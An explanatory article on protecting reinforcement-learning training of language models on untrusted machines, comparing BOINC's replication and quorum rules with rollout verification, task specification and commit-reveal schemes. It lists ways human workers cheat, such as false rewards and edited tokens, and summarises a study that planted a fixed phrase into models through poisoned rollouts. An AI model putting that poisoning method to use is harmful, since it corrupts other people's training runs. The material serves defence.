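# Replicated rollout tasks and quorum checks in reinforcement learning on untrusted machines

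## Why a training run would assign the same rollout twice

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a set of tasks. The model tries each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and some projects run that part on strangers' machines. The owner of such a machine may cheat, or the machine may be faulty. One defence is to request the same attempt from several machines with independent owners and accept it only when enough of them return the same result. BOINC, a platform that spreads scientific jobs over volunteers' home computers, is the best-known system that works this way. In a language-model run, each copy of the task is a replica, and the number of matching results required is the quorum.

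### How a model learns from rollouts

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The machine draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Because the tokens are drawn at random, answers to the same prompt can differ. A rollout is one complete attempt, consisting of the tokens, any steps the model takes in an environment such as a code sandbox, and a reward. The reward comes from a grader, a program that might compare the final answer with the known one or run unit tests on submitted code.

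The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of the loop. The trainer, the party that runs the process, picks a batch of B tasks. The current policy attempts each task G times, the grader scores the B × G rollouts, and the trainer uses the scores to update the policy's weights. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts, so rollouts go stale quickly and the trainer has to keep obtaining new ones.

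Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the usual way to turn scores into an update for reasoning models. It judges each rollout against the others from the same prompt:

advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the rollout's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four rollouts of one prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first rollout and lowers the probability of those in the others. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, though generating it would have taken just as much compute.

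### Why the work can go to strangers

Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time in an average training step on one workload and 58% on a variant with longer answers. They cite earlier measurements ranging from roughly 70% to over 90%.

Rollout generation is also easy to spread across machines. A worker, meaning a machine that generates rollouts, needs nothing from other workers while it writes, and it uploads little more than text. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a system that spreads generation over several cloud providers, remote machines claim prompts and return samples at their own pace. Training itself is much harder to spread out, because the machines must keep combining their gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the gradients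 of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB per trainer machine.

The worker does have to download the policy, about 62 GB at that size, and do so again whenever the trainer publishes a new version. Workers can keep generating while the next version downloads, because a policy that is a few steps old still produces usable rollouts. Most of the download is also redundant. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights do not change from one step to the next once the trainer has rounded them to the 16-bit format that workers use. Sending only the changed values cut the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the worker still ended up with exactly the trainer's 16-bit weights.

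Memory favours the split as well. Training keeps gradients and optimizer state next to the weights, and generation needs neither.

In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect applied these facts in INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2 Release* (Prime Intellect, 2025) presents it as the first model of its size trained by globally distributed reinforcement learning. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware could join. The launch post, *INTELLECT-2* (Prime Intellect), listed a machine with four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards, as sufficient. The technical report, *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025), describes outside contributors who generated the rollouts, trusted validators that decided which rollouts to accept, and a trusted cluster that did the training. The contributors' machines did about four times as much computing as the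 training cluster. Sending out a new policy took 14 minutes on average, but training could continue in the meantime because the trainer accepted rollouts from a policy two or more steps old.

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also generates rollouts on scattered machines, but it sets aside the permissionless case, where anyone can join, and the only integrity check it describes is rejecting rollouts in the wrong data format. That check is far too weak for a permissionless run, especially one that pays for rollouts. On the live network in Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a worker's score rises faster than its count of valid rollouts. The top worker submitted more than 7,000 per six-minute window, against about 128 for a single A100 data-centre card running the standard software. Templar Research credits the gap to more hardware and better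 engineering, which the scheme was supposed to encourage. But the scheme equally rewards any trick that reduces the compute a rollout needs and gets past the validator.

### What a bad worker can send back

The known faults fall under a handful of heads, and cheats have already tried several of them.

- Text from a smaller or quantized model. (Quantizing rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and time.) Templar Research caught workers writing their answers with a small model and then running the correct model once over the finished text, to produce the evidence that the validator asked for.
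- Text from an old checkpoint, that is, an earlier saved version of the policy. This spares the worker a download. A little lag does no harm: in Song and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable with rollouts up to six steps old and diverged at eleven. The trainer can only enforce such a limit if the version label on a rollout is true.
- Text that stops early. Long answers cost more to generate, so Jaghouar and colleagues check that each one either ends with a plausible end marker or reaches the maximum length.
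- Invented or altered text. Workers on the grail network edited the first few tokens of an answer so as to slip in the solution, after which the model no longer needed to reason and the answers became much shorter.
- A false reward. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the grader themselves, so the trainer received the reward as a claim. The validator checked that rewards lay within set bounds, and a 1 in place of a 0 lies within any sensible bounds.
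- Only the easy tasks. A worker that chooses its own problems can pick short or familiar ones. Jaghouar and colleagues closed this off by deriving each worker's tasks from its address, the training step and the number of rollouts it had already submitted, a calculation that the validator could repeat.

A false reward does more damage than a wasted rollout. If one worker in the group above, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, reports its failure as a success, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.5. That wrong answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1, so the update reinforces it, and the correct answer's advantage falls from +1.73 to +1.

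Altered text is an even worse problem, because the reward can be correct. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) planted a fixed phrase at the start of correct solutions to school-level maths problems. The grader checked only the format and final answer, so it gave these solutions full marks. GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a rollout, so training reinforced the planted phrase along with the correct reasoning. With one malicious participant in four, the honest participants' models were producing the phrase in almost all their answers after about 40 iterations. The models were small (1.5 billion parameters) and the experiment used no defence at that stage, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

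Honest people can produce bad rollouts, for example when a download of the weights arrives corrupted. To catch this, INTELLECT-2's workers compared a checksum of the weights with the trainer's before using them. A run may also have workers use lower-precision weights than the trainer's. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run that took all its rollouts from fourteen consumer Macs, whose weights had 8-bit precision where the trainer's had 16-bit. In another run, using a quantized model could be fraud, so whoever checks the rollouts has to know which computation the run specified.

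### Three workers and a quorum of two

Suppose the trainer wants one rollout of a maths problem. It sends workers A, B and C the same task, which specifies the prompt, the checkpoint and a sampling seed (the number that fixes the random draws). A task in a simulated environment would also need an environment seed to fix the starting state and any random events. With all of these fixed, honest workers should generate the same tokens.

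A trainer assigns the same rollout to machines A, B and C. A and B return the same 812 tokens and a reward of 0, while C returns 240 tokens and a reward of 1. The quorum is two, so the trainer accepts the result that A and B share, puts one copy of it into the training batch and rejects C's. The comparison doesn't show why C's result differed. C may have used a smaller model or an old checkpoint, or made up the answer, but the trainer doesn't need to know which for this batch. If C had returned the same 812 tokens as A and B with a reward of 1, the difference in reward alone would have exposed the mismatch.

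Replication is attractive because the trainer never has to run the policy itself or anticipate how workers might cheat. It only has to specify each task precisely enough that honest workers agree. Workers also can't cherry-pick, because the trainer assigns the tasks.

With only A and C, the trainer could have detected a fault but would have needed a third copy to determine which result to keep. Even two copies use a lot of compute. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking a different kind of distributed training, describes an earlier scheme that gave every worker one duplicate, so 160 of its 320 machines repeated the work of the other 160. In the three-worker example, the workers generate three rollouts and the trainer trains on one.

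The example also assumes that honest machines produce the same 812 tokens, which small numerical differences between graphics cards often prevent. It further assumes that A and B are not working together, since two colluding workers can satisfy a quorum of two with any text. INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 had a validator check single copies instead of replicating rollouts.

### Sixteen samples are not sixteen replicas

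GRPO already repeats each prompt, but it samples a separate response each time, so the trainer can't check one response by comparing it with the others. At each step, INTELLECT-2 generated 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, 4,096 rollouts in all.

But GRPO needs the 16 responses to a prompt to differ, because it learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts. Each response therefore gets its own random draws, and a group in which every response earns the same reward is useless. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded such groups and kept sampling until they had a full batch of groups with differing rewards. If 16 honest workers ran the same prompt with the same sampling seed, the trainer would receive 16 copies of one answer, and every advantage would be zero.

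Replicas with the same sampling seed can therefore be checked against each other token by token, but they add no training data. *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying language model output, relies on the same property when it replays the generation with shared randomness. After the check, the trainer should keep one copy and drop the rest before it computes advantages. If a duplicate of one failure stayed in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, and the update would push against that answer twice and against each of the other two failures once.

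Rollouts with different sampling seeds are real training data, but comparing them gives very little information about any one of them. If the policy solves a problem half the time, two honest workers who each attempt it once will report different rewards half the time. Larger samples help only slowly. Suppose two workers each make 16 attempts at that problem, and one secretly uses a weaker model that solves it 40% of the time. The honest worker should get about 8 right, give or take 2, and the dishonest worker about 6.4, which is too small a difference to prove cheating. Pooling results over many prompts could justify suspecting a worker, but it wouldn't identify which of the worker's rollouts to discard.

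Blagoev and colleagues' experiment with the planted phrase shows that giving several participants the same prompt offers little protection by itself. All the participants answered the same prompts, so each poisoned answer was grouped with honest ones. The honest answers did not expose the poisoned ones, because nobody expected the wording to match.

The number of samples per prompt and the number of replicas per sample are separate choices, and they multiply. A run that used INTELLECT-2's 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, with three replicas of every response, would send each of 4,096 different combinations of prompt and sampling seed to three workers. It would generate 12,288 rollouts per step to get 4,096 rollouts of training data.

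## How BOINC replicates jobs and accepts results

BOINC has managed replicated jobs on strangers' computers since 2004. It grew out of SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations, and about 50 scientific projects have used it. David Anderson, who led BOINC's development at the University of California, Berkeley, recounts its history in *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) and explains how it works in *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019). In BOINC's terms, a worker is a host, a replica is an instance, and a job is a program with its input files.

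### The life of a job

A host that receives an instance may return a correct result, crash, return a wrong result or never report back. The server learns of a crash as soon as the host reports it. To discover that a result is missing it has to wait, and to discover that one is wrong it usually needs another copy. Whoever submits the job chooses five settings to deal with these cases:

| Setting | What it controls |
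|---|---|
| delay_bound | How long a host has before the server gives up on its instance and creates a new one |
| min_quorum | How many successful results must be back before the validator compares them |
| init_ninstances | How many instances the server creates at the start (at least min_quorum) |
| max_error_instances | How many instances may fail before the server abandons the job |
| max_success_instances | How many instances may succeed without producing agreement before the server abandons the job |

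Anderson defines min_quorum as the number of results that the validator needs before it starts. The validator then accepts a result that a strict majority of them share. With a min_quorum of 2, both results must match, and with a min_quorum of 3, two matching results are enough.

The last setting protects against jobs whose output varies from run to run, such as sampling tokens from a language model without a fixed seed. Every host would finish such a job successfully, but no two results would match, and the server would keep issuing copies until it reached the limit.

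When a host asks for work, the server picks jobs for it. The server skips a job if the host would probably miss the deadline, given its speed and existing queue. It also skips a job if the same volunteer has already received an instance of it, so someone with ten computers can't fill a quorum from one account.

An example in BOINC's documentation has a min_quorum of 2, three initial instances and a deadline of 10 time units. By time 8 two results are back, and the validator finds that they agree. It picks one as the canonical result, which the project will treat as correct. The assimilator, a program that each project adapts to its own needs, then processes the canonical result once per job, for example by writing it to a database. The third result arrives at time 10, too late to change the outcome, but the validator still compares it with the canonical result to decide whether the volunteer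 gets credit.

The third instance guarded against delay. If the first two results had disagreed at time 8, the third would have arrived only two time units later to break the tie. A project that started with two instances would have had to create the third at time 8, and the host running it would have had until time 18 to return a result. When the first two results agree, the extra instance uses a third of the computing unnecessarily, unless it is still waiting on the server, in which case the server cancels it.

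Credit is a point score based on the amount of computing done. One unit represents a day's work by a processor that performs a billion operations per second on a standard benchmark. If the hosts that ran a job claim different amounts of credit, BOINC grants them all an average that gives outliers less weight. Credit is mainly used for leaderboards, but some volunteers cheat to get more of it. *SETI@home* (2025), a paper on the project's signal analysis, lists hacking for unearned credit as a cause of wrong results, alongside overheated or overclocked hardware and software bugs. In 2001 The New York Times reported signs of tampering in fewer than 1 percent of SETI@home's work units.

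BOINC grants credit only for validated results, but matching results don't prove that the hosts did the work. Most numbers tested in a prime search are not prime, so a host can skip the calculation, always report "not prime" and usually match an honest host. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also output something that depends on its intermediate steps. A reward of 0 or 1 is just as easy to guess, so a trainer that compares rollouts needs to compare their tokens too.

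### When correct results differ

The validator needs a definition of a match before it can count matching results. Processors and math libraries differ in how they round the last digits of a calculation, and every later step uses the rounded numbers.

The differences stay small in a numerically stable application, but in a divergent one they grow until two correct results look unrelated. If each step of a simulation doubles any difference, a discrepancy of one part in 10^16 grows to about the size of the value itself after 53 steps. Molecular simulations diverge in this way, and Anderson writes that different computers can get widely differing but equally correct answers from them.

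BOINC's wiki page *Job replication* describes several ways to handle replicas whose results are hard to compare. A project may not need replication if it has a good test for wrong results, such as checking that a simulated system conserves energy. The other methods all make the replicas' results comparable.

**Fuzzy comparison** accepts results that agree within a tolerance chosen by the project. SETI@home required two hosts to report frequencies within 0.1 Hz of each other and allowed quantities such as power to differ by at most 1%.

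A tolerance can make the outcome depend on the order in which results arrive. A post in an Einstein@Home forum thread, *Belated validation*, gives a made-up example with a tolerance of 0.1. Host A returns 6.40 and host B returns 6.51. These differ by 0.11, so the server needs a third result. Host C returns 6.45, which matches both. C's result becomes canonical, and all three hosts get credit. If A and C had reported first and the validator had picked A's result as canonical, B's result would have failed.

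Fuzzy comparison does not work for divergent applications, because honest results can differ from each other as much as they differ from a fake. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest results will also accept the fake.

**Eliminating discrepancies** means making every machine compute exactly the same bits. Anderson cites Eric McIntosh of CERN and colleagues, who did this for Fortran programs on the major platforms by carefully choosing compilers, compiler options and libraries. Checkpoint files, from which interrupted jobs resume, also have to keep full precision, or a job that was interrupted would resume from slightly different numbers than one that ran without stopping.

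According to BOINC's wiki, eliminating numerical differences between hosts' results is difficult and generally slows the application down. It also requires control over the software that hosts run. But SETI@home had 86 versions of its programs for different kinds of machine when Anderson described it, and BOINC lets volunteers compile their own versions.

**Homogeneous redundancy** compares results only between machines that should agree exactly. Michela Taufer, who built the first BOINC project, Predictor@home, devised it for molecular simulations. A project sorts hosts into numerical equivalence classes, so that hosts in the same class return identical results for its application. The server can send the first instance of a job to any host, but it sends further instances only to hosts in the same class. The validator can then require output files to match byte for byte.

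BOINC's early guide *Dealing with numerical discrepancies* defined a class as a combination of operating system and processor vendor, such as Windows XP and Intel. BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes the two current schemes, a coarse one with about 15 classes and a fine one with about 80, which separates processor families. Which one a project needs depends partly on how it compiles its program. World Community Grid found compiler options that gave identical results on every type of processor under Linux, so it could use the coarse scheme. Other projects can find their classes by experiment, merging fine classes whose results are identical or splitting coarse ones that keep producing mismatches.

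If the host classes are too coarse, honest hosts will fail validation. Classes that are too fine make it harder to find a second host for a job and more likely that colluding hosts are paired with each other. The server keeps on the order of a thousand instances ready to send, and if all of them belong to jobs committed to one class, hosts in other classes get no work. BOINC can prevent this by reserving part of this pool for each class in proportion to its computing power.

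Classes also go out of date as hardware changes. According to a note on the wiki page, which Anderson last edited in March 2026, the fine scheme doesn't reflect current processors.

With **homogeneous app version**, the server has every host run a given job with the same build of the program, for example the Windows build for Nvidia cards. Homogeneous redundancy doesn't ensure this, because its equivalence classes describe processors and operating systems. Two hosts in one class could still run the same job, one on a CPU and the other on a GPU, and get valid results that don't match.

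BOINC's *Homogeneous App Version* recommends using the same build for all replicas of a job only if a project is sure all its builds are correct, because results from different builds are no longer compared. If the GPU build has a bug, two honest hosts running it could return the same wrong answer and satisfy the quorum, whereas comparing GPU and CPU results would expose the problem. Any restriction that makes replicas more alike has this drawback to some degree.

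### Adaptive replication

When a project replicates every job, most of the checking falls on hosts that have done nothing wrong. BOINC's answer is to replicate less of the work that goes to hosts with a good record. Anderson describes the procedure, which works as follows:

1. The server keeps a count, N, of consecutive jobs on which the host's results have passed a comparison. It keeps a separate count for each program version, because a computer with a reliable CPU may have an unreliable GPU.
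2. Until N exceeds a threshold, the server replicates every job it sends to that host.
3. Above the threshold, the server decides at random whether to replicate each job. The probability falls towards zero as N grows. If the server creates no second instance, it accepts the host's result on its own.
4. If it does create one, the usual quorum rules apply. A wrong result ends the run of successes, and the host has to earn its exemption again.

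Hosts must not be able to predict which jobs will be checked. During SETI@home's trial of the scheme, the server randomly selected about 10% of the jobs done by very reliable hosts for checking and left the rest unchecked. It hid the details of each job until the host had finished, so volunteers couldn't do honest work only on the jobs that had a second copy.

An earlier version of the rule tracked an estimated error rate instead of a run of successes. A volunteer quoted it in *Scheduling configurations updated* (ignasi, 2009), a forum thread at GPUGRID, a project that runs on graphics cards. Each host's estimate started at 0.1. A correct replicated result multiplied it by 0.95, and an incorrect one added 0.1. A new host therefore needed 14 correct results in a row to get below 0.05. One wrong result would then have raised its estimate to about 0.15, and it would have needed 22 more correct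 results to get back below 0.05.

GPUGRID used a 5% cut-off differently, to choose hosts to redo failed jobs. Those hosts also had to return work within 24 hours on average, and about a quarter of all hosts qualified.

According to *SETI@home*, ordinary replication took 50% of the project's effective computing power, and adaptive replication cut the overhead to a few percent. But with adaptive replication, the server accepts some results without checking them. If it checks a trusted host's work 10% of the time and the host starts faking everything, it will accept nine false results on average before it catches one. That may be tolerable for a project that can recheck old results, but in a training run, the policy may have already learned from the false ones.

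A project can also check results more often when they matter more. MilkyWay@home, which models the galaxy, introduced this in 2010. Its administrator explained in *adaptive validation* (Travis, 2010) that the project would always validate a result that improved its search and would check the rest according to the host's error rate. A trainer could similarly check every rollout that has a large effect on the update, though it would need to catch false failures as well as false successes.

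### What SETI@home and Einstein@Home chose

SETI@home had about a million active participants at its peak, and sometimes more computers available than new data to process. Before it moved to BOINC in 2005, it handed out old jobs again to keep volunteers' computers busy, so this early redundancy had little to do with catching cheats. By one staff member's rough guess, the average job ran six or seven times, and on rare occasions the figure rose above 20 or 30.

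After the move to BOINC, SETI@home capped the number of copies at four. The fourth copy let volunteers get their credit sooner and gave some protection against a new processor whose results fell outside the tolerance. The project later settled on two copies, with a third only if the first two disagreed, and then adopted adaptive replication.

Einstein@Home, which searches for gravitational waves and pulsars, also used to send out four copies of each job, of which it needed three. One volunteer objected that this wasted a quarter of the computing time he donated. The project eventually reduced the number to two but refused to go lower.

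In a forum thread called *Quorum of one*, a volunteer asked why Einstein@Home couldn't copy the Clean Energy Project, part of World Community Grid, which was moving to accepting single results from reliable hosts with occasional random double checks. A staff member replied that the scientists behind the gravitational-wave search had discussed the idea at least twice and strongly rejected it each time. He gave other reasons for continuing to compare results in the pulsar searches. One search ran largely on GPUs and had an invalid rate 20 times that of the project's other searches, and astronomers used its results directly to decide where to point telescopes. Another used a program too new for the team to trust its results without a comparison.

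A volunteer later argued that the failure rates didn't matter, because the project could easily detect outright failures and discard them. He thought the important question was how often hosts returned wrong results for jobs they finished, and he suggested a study to measure this. His argument holds for crashes but not for a result that looks fine until another host contradicts it, because the project would never notice such a result with a quorum of one.

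Gravitational-wave searches also have reason to be strict about accepting results. A search that finds nothing can still set an upper limit on the strength of any signal, but only if the scientists trust the thousands of jobs that reported nothing. A missed signal does less harm to a project like SETI@home, where publishing such limits matters less.

### Where rollout tasks differ from BOINC jobs

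Many BOINC jobs have a single correct answer, apart from rounding. For example, all hosts that analyse the same SETI@home recording properly should find the same signals. A rollout has one expected text only if the trainer fixes the checkpoint and the sampling seed, and even then a rounding difference that changes one token can change everything after it. This makes a rollout more like Taufer's molecular simulations than a SETI@home job, and there is no obvious equivalent of the 0.1 Hz tolerance for comparing two answers that diverge halfway through.

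BOINC projects can also tolerate long delays. Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks for projects that need only high total throughput, and Climateprediction.net had jobs that took six months on some computers. If two results disagree, the server can create a third instance and wait again. Rollouts go stale much faster. If the trainer requests a tiebreaker only after a mismatch, the result may arrive too late to use, so the trainer has to request the extra copy in advance or discard the disputed rollout.

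Volunteers donate their computing time and pay for the hardware and electricity. Anderson estimates that a project with an average throughput of 1 petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) costs its scientists about $100,000 a year, while the same capacity from Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million. Running every job twice without slowing progress would add $42 million a year to the cloud bill, but a volunteer project would need more volunteers and hardly any more money. A training run that pays its workers has to pay for every replica, and the payments give those workers a stronger reason to cheat than a place on a leaderboard does.

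## Specifying a rollout task and assigning its replicas

INTELLECT-2 fined any worker whose file failed validation and removed that worker from the pool. If a trainer does the same to workers whose replicas disagree, it has to be sure it gave them the same task, including the same library versions. Otherwise an honest worker can be fined for running a slightly older version of a library.

### What the trainer has to fix

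Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which strangers sell language-model answers computed on their machines. Each job begins with a signed envelope that identifies the model weights by their hash and lists the versions of the inference software and tokenizer, the generation settings, the deadline and a hash of the input. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all.) The customer and the worker both keep a copy, so nobody can rewrite the terms afterwards. A rollout task needs all of this, plus a grader and often an environment.

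| Field | What the trainer fixes | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the complete weights | One worker runs an older policy |
| Prompt | Token numbers, and the template for later turns | The same text splits into different tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit, seed, and how the seed produces each draw | Equal probabilities lead to different tokens |
| Inference software | Version, numerical precision, permitted hardware | Results round differently |
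| Environment | Software image, starting state, seed, time limits | The same action has different effects |
| Tools | Versions, and the source of any outside data | The policy reads different replies |
| Grader | Version, and its treatment of crashes and timeouts | The same answer earns different rewards |

The trainer can hash the whole list and use the result as the task's ID. Two workers then have the same task exactly when their task IDs match.

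The checkpoint hash should cover the finished weights, because one worker may download the full model while another applies a series of small updates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, each update includes a checksum of the weights the worker should have after applying it, and the worker rejects the update if its weights don't match.

A task should specify its prompt as token numbers because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, trained a policy inside a commercial coding agent, which rebuilds the conversation before every model call. The rebuilt text can split into different tokens from those the policy saw, so they recorded the exact token numbers at each call. They also switched off the agent's background model calls, such as those that summarize long conversations. With replicas, if only one worker's software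 produced a summary, everything its policy wrote afterwards would change.

Even a complete specification doesn't guarantee equal outputs, because a model's numerical results can vary with batch size (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026).

### Tasks with an environment

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model trained in simulated worlds of files, searches and code, describes a fuller record. Each rollout starts from an unchangeable description of its world and runs in a fresh sandbox. So that it can replay a rollout, the Apodex team stores the world's seed, the versions of the world generator, tools and grader, every action and observation, file changes, and the reason the rollout ended.

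For replication, the trainer must fix the seed and the versions in advance as part of the task. The result consists of the actions, observations, file changes and reason for ending, which the validator compares.

Recording a seed is often not enough to reproduce a rollout. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed attempts by an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the declared seed, 42 of the 71 replays reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. Resetting the random number generator to that seed before every step raised the number to 68. Most of the mismatches with the declared seed alone came from logins, because the simulated login draws a random expiry time for each credential. Of the 30 attempts with at least two logins, one replayed correctly with the declared seed alone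 and 27 did with the resets. The specification therefore has to state both the seed and when the generator is reset to it.

Liu and Lu replayed fixed code, so a different expiry time changed the printed text and usually nothing else. When they compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 cases to four. But a live policy reads the printed text, and one changed character in its input can change what it writes.

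A version number is a weak way to pin down a task's software, because a label such as 1.2.0 may mean only that the release is compatible with older ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends packing the environment into a container image and naming it by the hash of its contents. Settings outside the image also matter. *Minari* (2026), a toolkit for reinforcement-learning datasets, lists a changed time limit among the differences that make two sets of scores incomparable. If the limit is in seconds, a slow machine can run out of time on a task that a fast one finishes, so a replicated task should set its limit in steps or tokens.

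Outside data causes the most trouble because two replicas that search the live web an hour apart may get different pages. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies saved responses. Replicas need controlled replay. Saved responses work only while the policy makes the same requests, so the trainer also needs a rule for requests that have no saved response.

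Two honest workers with identical tokens could still report different rewards if they use different scoring rules or training libraries. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, held agents' outputs fixed and changed only the rules for scoring and reporting them, which moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points. They also found that two common training libraries handle a broken grader differently. Verifiers assigns a reward of 0 when the reward program crashes, while TRL treats a missing reward as missing.

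Replication can't fix a faulty task, because honest workers will all report the same wrong outcome, such as an undeserved failure. Li and colleagues ran all 14,601 of their terminal tasks before training and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because the starting state failed the task's own check.

### INTELLECT-2's rule for choosing tasks

INTELLECT-2 had no list of tasks to hand out. Each worker calculated its own:

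1. The worker asks the trainer's server for the current step. The server returns the earliest step that still lacks enough rollouts.
2. The worker computes a seed: *node address × step + number of submissions for that step*. The node address is the worker's ID on the network, treated as a number.
3. It uses the seed to draw problems from the dataset, which held 285,000 maths and coding tasks.
4. It generates the answers and uploads them.
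5. The validator knows the address, the step and the number of earlier submissions. It computes the same seed, repeats the draw and rejects the file if the problems differ.

In step 100, a worker whose address is 7 uses seed 700 for its first submission, 701 for its next, and so on. If 701 produces hard problems, the worker can't move on to 702, because its submission count rises only when it submits something. It also can't submit old answers to familiar problems, since the validator requires answers to the problems that 701 selects.

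Because the formula contains nothing secret, a worker can calculate its problems for every future step and stay idle when they look likely to need a lot of compute. The formula also covers only the choice of problems. For the tokens, Jaghouar and colleagues describe statistical checks on how probable the chosen tokens were, but these would not stop a worker from generating several answers honestly and submitting the one it preferred.

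The formula also prevents replication because it includes the worker's address. A worker with address 9 starts step 100 at seed 900 and draws different problems than worker 7. The two may draw the same problem by chance, but the formula doesn't make them choose the same tokens.

Blagoev and colleagues call this kind of arrangement vertical, because each machine generates all the answers to its own prompts. In their horizontal arrangement, the machines work on the same prompts but divide up the answers, so it produces no replicas either.

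### Sending one task to k workers

The smallest change to INTELLECT-2's formula replaces the node address with a group number. If workers 7, 9 and 12 form group 5, all three start step 100 at seed 500 and draw the same problems. They would also have to derive their sampling and environment seeds from that seed. But fixed groups work badly because one slow member delays everything the group does, and two dishonest members who find each other can cheat on every task from then on.

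It is better to separate the task from the workers who receive it. Suppose the trainer numbers the rollouts it wants in a step from 1 to 4,096, the size of an INTELLECT-2 batch. For rollout number *j* it computes:

task seed = H(run, step, *j*)

rank of worker *w* = H(*ρ*, step, *j*, *w*)

The output of the hash function H looks random but is the same for everyone who computes it. The task seed determines the problem, the sampling seed and any environment seed. It doesn't depend on the worker, so all the replicas use the same one. The trainer then sends the task to the *k* workers with the lowest ranks. *ρ* is a random number that the trainer draws for each step, so the groups change from task to task. With *k* = 3 and 512 workers, each worker gets 24 tasks per step on average. A run that compares results only within one class of hardware would rank the workers of that class.

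As in INTELLECT-2, the validator can recompute the task seed to check that the worker answered the right problem, and the rank to check that the worker was allowed to answer it.

Equal shares don't suit machines of different speeds, though, and INTELLECT-2's workers ranged from consumer cards to full data-centre servers. A trainer could instead wait for a worker to ask for work and then pick an unfilled task at random, skipping any that the same owner already holds, as BOINC does. Faster machines would ask more often and so get more work. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the trainer had picked at random. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking language-model answers on a blockchain, assigns workers with a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that it was computed correctly. Anyone can then check that the scheduler didn't deliberately put colluding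 workers on the same task.

### Why workers must not predict the assignment

If *ρ* is public before registration closes, a cheat can create addresses on his own computer, calculate where each would rank for a given task, and register only the useful ones. With 512 workers already in the pool and *k* = 3, a new address has a 3 in 513 chance of receiving that task. On average it takes about 170 attempts to find one that does, and about as many again to find a second. The cheat would then hold two of the three replicas, enough for a quorum of two, after a moment's computing. If the trainer publishes *ρ* only after registration closes, the cheat has to register before he can calculate the ranks, so his odds depend on how many of the workers he controls.

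The trainer shouldn't be able to influence *ρ* either. It can take the number from a public source of randomness. According to TAO Daily's *One Covenant*, the grail network uses drand for this, a service that publishes new random values at regular intervals.

A run that replicates only some of its tasks also has to hide which ones until the workers have finished, as SETI@home did. Lin and Zhang do the same for audits. When a worker delivers its result, a public log records a receipt containing the result's hash. A new random value appears only after the deadline for logging receipts. Anyone can then hash the receipt together with that value and convert the output to a number between 0 and 1. The job is audited if that number is below the audit rate, so a rate of 0.1 audits about one job in ten. Workers can't predict which jobs will be audited, and the operator can't secretly exempt a favoured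 worker. A job with no receipt goes to a dispute process, so a cheating worker gains nothing by withholding one.

A trainer could use this draw to decide which rollouts get a second replica. But the second worker would start only after the first had finished, which would roughly double the time to generate a replicated rollout.

### Commit first, reveal later

The easiest way to pass a quorum is to copy another worker's result. Suppose workers A, B and C have the same task and upload their results to storage that all three can read. A uploads first, and B submits a copy of A's file as its own. The trainer receives two matching results and pays for two computations when only one took place. If A's result is wrong, A and B outvote C, which did the work honestly. If A expects to be copied, it can upload random text, and the quorum will accept a rollout that nobody computed.

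The usual remedy is to make every worker commit to its answer before it can see the others:

1. Each worker finishes its rollout and computes H(task ID, its own address, a random number it keeps secret, the rollout). It sends the trainer only this hash.
2. The trainer waits until it has the hashes it needs, or until the deadline, and then accepts no more for that task.
3. The workers send their rollouts and secret numbers.
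4. The trainer recomputes each hash. It discards any rollout that doesn't match its hash and compares the rest.

Without the address in the hash, B could copy A's hash in step 1, wait for A to reveal its rollout and secret number, and then submit both. Including the address means B needs A's rollout to build a valid hash of its own, and A hasn't revealed it yet. The secret number prevents B from guessing A's answer when there are few possibilities. If workers hashed only a reward, B could compute the hashes for 0 and 1 and see which one matched A's.

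A worker may also refuse to reveal its result after seeing that the others disagree with it. The trainer should count this as a failed replica, because otherwise dishonest workers could withdraw whenever they were about to fail the quorum check.

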